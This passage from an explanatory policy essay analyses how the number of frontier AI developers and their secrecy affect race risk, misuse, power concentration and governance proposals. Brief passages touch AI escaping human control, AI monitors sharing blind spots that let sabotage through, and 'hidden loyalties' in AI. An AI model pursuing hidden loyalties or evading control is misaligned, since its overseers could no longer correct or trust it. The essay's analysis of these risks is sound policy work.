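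The sums are different if nobody knows any capabilities, including their own. With n teams, each wins one time in n. Cutting safety by a small amount, x, raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, which is worth s × e × x/µ to it. The cut also adds x to the risk of disaster whenever the team wins, which costs it x/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when:

s = µ / (e × n)

If there are two teams and µ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. The table gives the chance of disaster for those values of µ and e, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

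| Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the runner-up is usually closer behind. Each team is also less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

Knowledge adds to the danger because a team that learns it is weak will take more risks, and a team that learns a rival is close will cut its precautions. Knowing rivals' capabilities doesn't change the risk in the table, but it does when capability matters more than risk-taking. For example, with two teams and µ at 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

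Even in this model, fewer teams and more secrecy are not always safer. For two teams with a µ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 percent when each knows only its own capability, but 42 percent when they also know each other's. If µ is 5 instead and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

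### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one side performs better by an amount d, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and over 99 percent when m is 50.

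In the main example, letting rivals know each other's capabilities is more dangerous only when m, which measures how decisive the race is, is above about 6. In less decisive races it is safer, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this effect outweighs the danger from rivals who discover that they are close and still cut corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. Secrecy made the missile race worse. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviet Union kept the real number secret, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and America built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 America had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite, the United States, which was close behind,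 rushed to catch up. The researchers chose these examples to explain their model, so the examples are weak evidence that the model is right.

In late 2026, the leading AI companies were about a month apart and everyone could see their scores. That combination is dangerous if a small lead decides the race. So far a small lead has decided very little, since different companies kept taking first place. An intelligence explosion could make a small lead much more decisive by turning it into a large one.

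*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they chose it often even in the version with the highest risk to themselves. A clear leader might therefore be careful while its pursuers neglect safety. Their neglect would be harmless in the original model, where only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in reality a company in third place can also have an accident.

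### Why companies might race against their own interests

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even when building the AI is expected to do all of them more harm than good.

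An invented example shows how this can happen. Winning is worth 100 to a company, and a catastrophe is worth −300. If two companies race, each is equally likely to win, and there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Each expects 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 300, or −55. If one drops out, the other continues more slowly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 25 percent. The company that dropped out can no longer win, so it expects −75. Both therefore stay in, although both would prefer that nobody built the AI. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that such companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

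This may explain why executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. It also gives them a selfish reason to want regulation, because a rule that binds everyone would get them out of a bad bet. Reducing the number of companies can also help. But when there are only a few, giving each of them more resources may make them safer, because they would have enough for both speed and precautions. Limits on computing power could make them less safe.

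Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the number of developers with another remedy, a common limit on speed. He models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going more slowly gives safety research more time. A company will accept another month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated risk by at least:

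N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. A month's head start improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize by k, about 7.5 percent, and p is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies and a p of 0.5, the total is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. Under a rule that moved all the companies together, their chances of winning would stay the same and the whole risk would count, so a delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by just 0.25 percent.

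| | Risk reduction that justifies a month's delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies racing | 10.6% | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 8.3% | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 5.0% | 53% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.25% | 6% |

Going from three companies to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while binding all three to a common rule lowers it by 69 points. If only one of the three slowed to the common pace, the others would slow a little, but the risk would still be 57 percent. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race, though its audits might make the companies' work safer.

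Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded, and fitted the model to it, so it is an assumption rather than a finding. When he starts from 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent. The size of the benefit therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is, which nobody knows. But in both versions the common rule achieves most of the risk reduction that supporters of concentration want from a monopoly.

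### Two models in which secrecy is the problem

Gan's model gives a reason to doubt that secrecy is safer. In the model, if every company immediately published all its discoveries, they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule, even without the rule. No company could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each would also know that its research made every company's AI more dangerous, including its own.

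Real publication is slower and less complete. A company that publishes after six months still has a six-month head start, and it can keep its best work private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the papers without publishing their own. Partial openness might be the worst arrangement, because it narrows the gap between companies but still lets one win.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two companies would hold back voluntarily. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, and the companies can develop AI faster than that. If the best AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, there is a continuing chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. The companies race if that chance is low, but they can settle at a safe pace if it is high, because racing all the time doesn't pay even against a rival that never slows down. At levels in between,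 either outcome is possible, and companies that keep to the safe pace do so because they know that cheating would start a race.

Hidden models make restraint harder at those middle levels. Suppose two companies agree to go at half speed, and one secretly goes at full speed. It gains half a month's progress on its rival every month. If the rival finds out after one month, the cheater is two weeks ahead, but if the rival finds out only when the model is released nine months later, the lead is four and a half months. Nine months is the upper end of Kokotajlo's guess for how long companies keep new capabilities to themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that beyond a certain delay, companies do better by cheating and the agreement collapses.

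The two models reach different conclusions because Fudenberg and Koh let companies watch and punish each other over time, which requires them to see what their rivals are doing. Armstrong and his colleagues assume that each team chooses its safety level once, so information about rivals can only change how much risk it takes.

### Fewer hands

Even without a race, more developers could mean more misuse. Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the original race model, gives an example in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He imagines that biotechnology makes it cheap to create a microbe that can devastate the natural environment, while protection remains far too expensive. If many independent groups had the technology, one of them would eventually release the microbe through an accident, blackmail or war.

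If each group had a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 3 percent with three groups, about 10 percent with ten, and almost 100 percent with a thousand. This is a strong argument against giving dangerous abilities to everyone but a much weaker one against having ten developers instead of three.

A company with a billion users can still refuse dangerous requests, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Nobody can do this once a model's weights are on other people's computers. The misuse argument therefore applies mainly to open-weight models. It is a reason to keep weights secret, but not to hide a model's capabilities from the public.

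The danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence. In cybersecurity, the same AI that finds a software flaw for a thief can find it for the company that wrote the software. Access to the same AI may not help defenders against a microbe that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

### Time to be careful

Bostrom also thinks a leader with a comfortable margin could slow down and still stay ahead. If a developer needs six months to make a finished AI safe and a rival is only one month behind, the developer loses its lead by stopping to do that work. It could also lose its lead by using a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. And with more rivals, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

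Publishing methods makes this worse because it lets reckless developers catch up with careful ones. If everyone had the same algorithms, careful developers could stay ahead only by having more computing power or data.

This argument doesn't fit 2026 well. The three leading companies already hid most of their methods and were still only about a month apart, so secrecy hadn't given any of them a six-month lead. To get that much time, one of them would have to pull much further ahead, or they would have to merge or agree to wait for each other. A leader with that much time would also need a reason to pause, and might use the time to make more money instead.

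### Inspections and agreements

Inspectors can watch a few companies more closely than they can watch many. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At that pace, one team could assess the three leading companies in under eight months but would need more than four years to assess twenty.

But secrecy makes inspection harder, and METR could do its work only because Anthropic agreed to it. Someone who favours fewer developers because they are easier to inspect should want them to hide less, at least from the inspectors. A company with no close rival may also be harder to discipline, since the government might depend on its AI.

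A small group can reach an agreement more easily, too. Six companies signed the White House accord, and getting sixty to accept the same text would have been much harder. But small groups can also agree on things that hurt everyone else. Companies that meet to set safety standards could discuss prices at the same meetings, and Fudenberg and Koh note critics' fears that rules meant to slow AI would mostly protect existing companies and their profits.

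### Which things to keep secret

Bostrom judges openness about source code and openness about safety separately because they have very different effects. He considers both the "control problem" of making advanced AI do what its designers intend and the "political problem" of getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

| What developers share | Possible benefit | Possible danger | Bostrom's judgement |
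|---|---|---|---|
| **Code and scientific methods** | A small group is less likely to keep the gains | A closer race, with no time to pause | Useful early on, risky near the end |
| **Safety methods and risk analysis** | Outsiders can find mistakes | Some details may reveal other secrets | Good |
| **Capabilities and forecasts** | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
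| **Goals and governance** | Rivals have less reason to fear each other | Little | Generally good |

He expects outsiders to help more with safety than with capability. A developer that overestimates what its AI can do will soon find out, because the AI will fail at its tasks, but it may not learn that it has overestimated the AI's safety until something goes badly wrong.

A company could publish its code now and stop when AI became dangerous. Bostrom sees a drawback in this plan, because one reason to want openness is to stop a small group from keeping the benefits of AI to itself, and a company that can stop sharing at any time hasn't promised to continue. OpenAI's founders privately discussed much the same plan in 2016.

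When Bostrom wrote his paper, the major AI companies still published most of their research, so he mainly asked whether they should become even more open. By late 2026 they withheld a great deal, including some of the safety information he thought they should share. His paper therefore gives some support to secrecy about methods, but very little to the secrecy the companies now practise.

### Claude Mythos Preview

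In April 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict a dangerous ability to a few organisations. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave these organisations access to the model so that they could find flaws in their own products before attackers did. The first members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

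*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company published a 244-page description of the model, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling. In Bostrom's terms, the company was open about the model's capabilities but kept the model itself secret.

Some outsiders approved of the restriction, including Willison (2026), who accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed time to prepare.

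Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its safeguards passed high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the website mythos.one, trusted partners could use a version called Mythos 5 without some of those safeguards.

Outside reviews are mixed on whether the restriction helped. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That suggests Anthropic had a good reason for caution. But extra time helps only if people use it to repair their software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 that had been sent to the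 software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed.

Some of the unfixed flaws may be minor, and maintainers may have repaired others without telling Anthropic. These figures also don't show what attackers would have done if everyone had been able to use the model in April. But they suggest that finding flaws was no longer the slowest part of the job. A longer restriction, or more money for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, might have achieved more.

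The delay couldn't have lasted forever. Barry estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking. If that held for Mythos, anyone could have downloaded a similar model by October or November, whatever Anthropic did.

A policy that reduces misuse by limiting access to AI also gives more power to whoever decides who gets access. Under this restriction, Anthropic, rather than a public authority, decided who got protection first. It had sensible reasons to start with large companies whose products billions of people use. But the first group included Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, while a small software company outside the programme had to wait.

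### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about advanced AI was bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI to seize power. He explains in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* why he now thinks secrecy is worse.

First, he believes the race is happening anyway. He used to expect rivals to speed up when a company announced a breakthrough, but he now thinks they will go about as fast as they can whatever they hear. He also expects the Chinese government to learn the important secrets by spying, so secrecy would mostly hide them from the American public.

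He also worries more about the people in charge. His earlier plan was for good people to build the technology before bad people did. He now expects events to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted to abuse their power. They might, for example, hold on to power for fear that a court would punish them for their earlier reckless decisions.

Secrecy also leaves very few people to catch mistakes. Kokotajlo expects that in a secret project, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks openness could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem.

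His compromise is to reveal what the AI can do and why its developer thinks it is safe, but to keep the weights secret so that terrorists can't use them. He suggests that companies should:

- publish their best internal test scores once their models reach an agreed level;
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally;
- publish a "safety case", an argument for why the public isn't in danger, and keep it up to date;
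- let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

Kokotajlo's plan is close to what Bostrom recommended, except that Kokotajlo is much less worried about revealing capabilities. He admits that his plan would let some dangerous people learn about new capabilities sooner, and says he isn't confident in the details.

Google's change of course after ChatGPT appeared is evidence against his first reason. But Google wasn't moving as fast as it could in 2022, whereas by late 2026 the leading companies were releasing new models within days of each other and spending as much as they could raise. News of a rival's breakthrough has less effect on a company already moving at full speed, so Kokotajlo's claim is more convincing now than it would have been then.

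A commenter on his article raised a different objection, that publicity wouldn't spread power. Whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent AI would have the power, and knowing that the AI exists wouldn't let the public choose them. If a company announced such an AI, the US government might take it. This is a good reason to doubt that openness is enough. But it doesn't show that secrecy is better, since people can't demand a say in a decision they have never heard of.

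### One developer, one mistake

If one company built all the most capable AI, a single training mistake could affect every copy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that important institutions that depend on the same models may fail at the same time.

Suppose an AI checks software for hidden sabotage and misses it 10 percent of the time. If three AIs check the same software and make unrelated mistakes, all three will miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. If all three have the same blind spot, they may catch no more sabotage than one would.

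Having many companies doesn't guarantee different blind spots. Bostrom points out that developers who share code and algorithms will tend to build similar AIs with similar flaws. Distillation could copy flaws too. Several developers working separately would provide the best check, which is an argument for some secrecy about methods but against having only one developer. They would also have to show each other enough of their finished models to check them.

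### The fight to be the last one left

Even if one careful developer would be safer than several, the world would still have to get from several to one. That might go smoothly if the companies merged by agreement. But if each tried to outlast the others, they would all have more to gain from winning and more to lose from being cautious.

In Gan's model, the risk with three companies is 49 percent when the prize makes up one quarter of the industry's value, 75 percent when it makes up half, and 81 percent when it makes up three quarters. A company that expects to become the only survivor is competing for a very large prize.

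Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at a fixed speed, however fast the companies go, and so do Fudenberg and Koh. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race between two powers such as the United States and China, makes the same assumption. But researchers do much of their safety work by studying the latest AI, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race gives them less time with each generation. A race also draws staff and computing away from safety. A company that races to be the one that makes AI safe may therefore leave itself too little time to do so.

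Rivalry between countries has similar effects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this rivalry would encourage secrecy, hinder public debate and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Officials might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind would be worse.

Sharing the wealth from AI could make the race safer without changing the number of developers. Companies that expected to do well even if a rival won would have less reason to cut corners. Bostrom suggests that AI developers could own shares in each other or promise to use advanced AI for the common good. In the original race model, halving the enmity between two teams that know each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent. A windfall payment to the public wouldn't reassure a rival company's shareholders,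 but it might reassure a rival country if its people received some of the money.

### Facts and values

Much of this dispute is about facts, some of them hard to establish. People disagree about how much a small lead matters, whether rivals speed up when they hear of a breakthrough, whether foreign spies already know what companies hide from the public, and whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. Someone who changed their mind about these facts could reasonably change their mind about secrecy, as Kokotajlo did.

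Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same evidence. Bostrom notes that almost 1 percent of people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all those deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by nearly one percentage point to save as many people alive today as would die because of the delay. Someone who also counts all the people who might live in the future would accept the same delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

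People also disagree about how much a say in the future is worth. Suppose that handing AI to one secretive company lowered the chance of extinction from 10 to 8 percent but raised the chance of permanent rule by a small group from 5 to 30 percent. Someone who thought life under such a group would be comfortable might accept that trade, while someone who thought it would be little better than extinction would refuse.

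Enmity combines disagreements about facts and values. American executives often say that they must stay ahead of China. Their argument depends partly on how a Chinese company or its government would use advanced AI, which is a difficult question of fact. It also depends on how much extra risk of disaster people should accept to keep China from getting ahead. That is a question of values, and an American, a Chinese citizen and someone in Kenya may have good reasons to answer it differently.

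## Whether public, international or decentralised development would do better

Someone in Kenya has no vote over Anthropic and would have none over a laboratory run by the United States government. Taking AI away from companies would therefore help most people only if the new arrangement improved at least some of four things: who controls the technology, what stays secret, who gets the income, and how likely a disaster is. Some critics want a network that nobody owns, and others want governments to own or run the developers. A more modest approach would keep the companies but regulate them more strictly.

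### A network that nobody owns

Goertzel proposes running advanced AI on computers scattered around the world. His system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that improve through a process like evolution. It would run on ASI:Chain, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep and no single one can rewrite). Outsiders could read the steps of Hyperon's reasoning, whereas they mostly have to infer the goals of today's language models from their behaviour.

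Goertzel writes that whether decentralised development would be safer than closed development depends on seven "hinges". The first is whether advanced AI needs giant data centres. If it does, governments can find the few sites that matter and limit what happens there. Goertzel expects Hyperon to need only ordinary computers or modest server farms, because its learning methods require less communication between distant machines. If he is right, nobody could enforce a pause, and people could choose only which kind of decentralised AI they wanted.

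Decentralised AI would be safe only if nobody could do much damage with a private copy. Goertzel expects a copy to be weak because it would lack the network's shared knowledge and other participants, and he expects the network to improve faster than any group that broke away. Whoever governs the network must also want what is good for people and be competent enough to act on it. Safety also depends on how easily people can see what the AI is doing, how suddenly it improves, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

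If four of these conditions (no need for data centres, weak copies, a lasting lead for the network and good governance) each had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 24 percent. Goertzel could reply that he is designing Hyperon to make these conditions more likely, but he concedes that his case has weak points. Terrorists might need an AI only a tenth as capable as the network's to design a deadly virus. A state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself, and the richest participants might take over its governance.

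A method that works on ordinary computers would probably also work in a data centre. If Hyperon succeeded, Google could run the same code on far more machines than volunteers could offer. Goertzel would then have to show that the network's participants contribute more than Google's extra computing power does.

He has a large stake in the matter. He leads the team that builds Hyperon, and his project has a digital token, which he discussed in a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. By his own account, his systems don't yet beat the big companies' models in important practical ways, though he writes that they are not far from doing so.

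### Training over the internet

The best evidence on whether AI needs data centres comes from teams that train ordinary language models over the internet. Their main problem is communication. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and computers that share the work have to exchange these adjustments. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up about 144 gigabytes, which would take about three seconds to send over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second, but more than three hours over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. These teams therefore compress their updates and send them less often.

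Volunteers also bring different kinds of machines and can leave at any moment. *Agora* (2026) points out that hardware fails often even in data centres, where one operator owns all the chips. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

Despite these obstacles, *Covenant-72B* (2026) reported in March that a project open to anyone had trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. The model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in data centres, including Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which came out in July 2023. By this comparison, decentralised training was more than two and a half years behind, while the best open-weight models from companies trail by months.

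*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey published in June, found decentralised training promising mainly for models with a few billion parameters and called for a proper cost comparison. In October, *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) still credited recent progress almost entirely to a few companies with vast central data centres. Goertzel's first condition therefore fails for today's leading language models. It might hold for a different kind of AI, but nobody has demonstrated one that competes with these models.

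If his network succeeded, little about it would stay secret, and no company could shut everyone else out. The income would probably go to people who supplied computing or owned tokens, so the poor countries he worries about would gain more as users than as owners. The network would also be hard to switch off after a serious mistake.

### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, argues for openness in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. In July 2026 he proposed that universities, companies, governments and philanthropists build a "research commons". It would give independent scientists enough computing power, and access to good enough models, to work at the frontier without joining a company. His case doesn't depend on new hardware or a blockchain. He takes the danger of AI-designed weapons seriously, but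 thinks technology becomes safe when many people can find its mistakes.

His precedent is the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open so that anyone could build on them. But adopting an open protocol costs almost nothing, while Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Open protocols also didn't stop Google and Meta from dominating search and social media.

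Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes limited resources will push its researchers towards designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. A commons that stayed a year behind couldn't stop a company from exploiting its lead, but it would support independent experts who could check the company's claims.

The funders of a public or international lab would have a lot of influence over who got computing time, and the lab would have little income to share. Its effect on the risk of misuse would depend on what it released. It could publish its methods and safety research but let only approved researchers use the weights of dangerous models.

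### Half the shares for the public

Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should share in the wealth AI models create because the models learned from the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people. On 18 June 2026, he introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on large AI companies, payable in shares.

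Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly dividend of 5 percent from the proposed fund would give every American more than $1,000. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm the members. The commission would use its votes to block company decisions it thought harmful.

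The $7 trillion covers much more than the frontier developers. American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, says the bill would also tax companies that provide AI computing or make advanced robots. People's Policy Project (2026), a think tank that defends the bill, puts the public's share of Anthropic, OpenAI and a separated Gemini business at over $1 trillion. A 5 percent dividend on $1 trillion would pay each American only about $150.

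The fund might also have to choose between income and control. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise money. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in a decade. Even at the start, half the votes would let the commission block a decision but not force one through. At Anthropic, the founders could also use their special share to outvote the commission, unless the law cancelled that share.

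The economist Dean Baker objects that public ownership would give President Trump more power over private businesses. People's Policy Project replies that Trump already puts pressure on companies the government has no stake in, such as the broadcaster CBS, and has done little with the enterprises it does own. But government enterprises such as the Postal Service and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, can't help a president watch his opponents or break into their computers, so how little Trump has done with them is weak evidence about how a president would use AI.

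In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier warn that owning shares would tie the public interest to company profits. If a safety rule cut the value of these companies by $1 trillion, the fund would lose $500 billion, or nearly $1,500 for each American. Voters who relied on the dividend might oppose the rule. The fund would also have a reason to keep the companies' methods secret, because its shares would lose value if rivals copied those methods.

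Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders' AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026) favours an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions build and run their own models. A public developer could charge no more than its costs and publish its methods. But it would need steady funding from politicians and would add another competitor to any AI race.

Goertzel distrusts state control too, because he thinks a state mainly pursues its own dominance. Even the proposed dividend would go only to Americans.

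Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But Fortune (2026) quoted Trump speaking favourably of "a partnership with the American public" that would let people benefit from the companies' success. Ma (2026) reported that Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed government stakes.

### One Western project

With public shareholders, several companies would still compete. A more drastic plan would merge Western AI development into a single project, probably under the US government. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad.

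Merging the American companies into one project would end most of the race between them. It would also pool their chips, which might increase America's lead over China and so leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow America down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to pause it when a pause was most important.

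The effect on theft is just as uncertain. If three companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing their model weights to spies in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 27 percent. A single project would have only one set of defences and more money to spend on them, but it would be a more valuable target. It would be safer than the three companies only if it kept its own risk below 27 percent.

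It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best models to keep customers, while a single project could keep its best model for itself. The government could promise to share access, but Hadshar and Davidson point out that it could abandon that promise much more easily than a company could give up sales it needs to survive. There would also be no rival developer with the skill and motive to expose hidden loyalties in the AI. For these reasons, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good.

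They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at under 10 percent. Someone who thought it was 50 percent could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer a single project. They also describe a more limited version of such a project, which would only pre-train models and test them for safety. Private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. They would share the cost of data centres and training runs, starting with a pilot project, and might eventually absorb the remaining private projects. His model is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which several countries paid for and a private company built. He notes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost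 overruns.

Belfield ranks this partnership above both private and purely national development for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he says experts don't agree on them.

The allies might have little control. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and consult the others, who could complain or leave. A threat to leave would carry weight from the Netherlands or Taiwan, which supply essential chipmaking machines and chips, but much less from a country that contributed only money. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, but the United States afterwards refused to share the bomb with them.

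Strong protection against spies might require researchers to get security clearances and leave their phones outside windowless rooms. Belfield warns that such secrecy can stop people from checking each other's facts, as it did in the Cold War. He doubts the companies would join willingly without profits, so they would still make them, and the public would depend on taxes or on whatever share its governments negotiated.

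Belfield assumes that frontier AI will need ever larger data centres, and says his proposals would be much less attractive if distributed training improved. Goertzel makes the opposite assumption, but the evidence so far favours Belfield's.

Public and international projects would both move power from companies to governments. That would reassure people who mainly fear chief executives, but researchers who study coups also worry about heads of government. If there were three independent developers, one might refuse a president's illegal order or tell the public about it. Refusal would be much less likely if there were only one developer and the president appointed its managers.

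### An Intelsat for AI

International control would at least divide power over advanced AI among governments. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. But CERN's research has few military uses, so rivals can work there together. Belfield considers a joint AI project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

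Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a more commercial precedent. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested money, earned returns and got free access to the technical information. The system covered the globe by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly for over a decade.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States found such a project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and some of the countries that chipmaking depends on. The project would hire companies to build the AI, and its members would ban training frontier AI outside it.

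| | Intelsat in 1964 | MacAskill's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **American share of votes** | 60.1%, and never below 50.5% | 52% |
| **Important decisions** | The US plus members with 12.5% of votes, or 8.5% for some decisions after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| **Who owns the shares** | Members, who earn returns on what they invest | US 52%, other founders 15%, countries that follow the rules 10%, later investors 23% |

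With nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree before the project could release a model's weights or change the goals it trained AI to pursue. Companies could buy shares but couldn't vote. If they bought all 23 percent available to them and only the countries' shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise from 52 to 68 percent. The United States could then decide everything alone if not for the rule about founders.

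Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 percent of the project without having to invest. MacAskill would divide half of this equally between countries and half by population. If the project paid out a profit of $2.4 trillion, the Central African Republic would receive about $700 million, or roughly $130 per person. India would receive about $15 per person, because the half divided equally gives small countries more per person. These payments would not replace wages, but they are one answer to Goertzel's question about who would pay people there.

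MacAskill wants to make it hard for the United States to take over the project. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights and could use a switch to shut down the data centres. But half the data centres would be in the United States, and a model usually has to be decrypted before it can run. American officials planning a takeover would try to copy the decrypted model or disable the switches first.

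MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, though he worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. A monopoly would give the project time to slow down at dangerous moments. He would also have it fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would probably bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for more control over what happens next.

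Intelsat's members renegotiated their agreement in the early 1970s and capped America's vote at 40 percent. A country with a majority stake in superintelligence would have much more to lose by accepting such a cap. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that if progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI, whoever runs it, might decide what happens to the world. Shares and votes in the project would then protect other countries only if the people running it continued to honour those rights.

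### Rules for the companies that exist

Keeping several companies equally capable would also prevent one from dominating. Cotra rejects that approach because a close race leaves less time for safety and governments would find it hard to keep the companies level. She suggests instead requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

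The first rule would make it harder to keep a lead hidden. If Anthropic used a model for research, its rivals, its critics and the government could buy access to the same model. They would know what it could do and could use it to defend themselves.

Requiring companies to sell any model they use internally would also conflict with some kinds of caution. A strict version would have forced Anthropic to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone or stop using it. An exception for dangerous models could defeat the rule's purpose, since the most powerful models are usually the most dangerous. A better solution might be to require outside safety tests before a company uses a model internally. No one, including the company, could use a model that failed, and one that passed would go on sale.

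The company might also charge a price nobody could pay. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring cheap access to models close to the leader's best. They also suggest making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. Selling the weights would limit the leader's lead but cost it much of its profit, and would give thieves more copies to steal.

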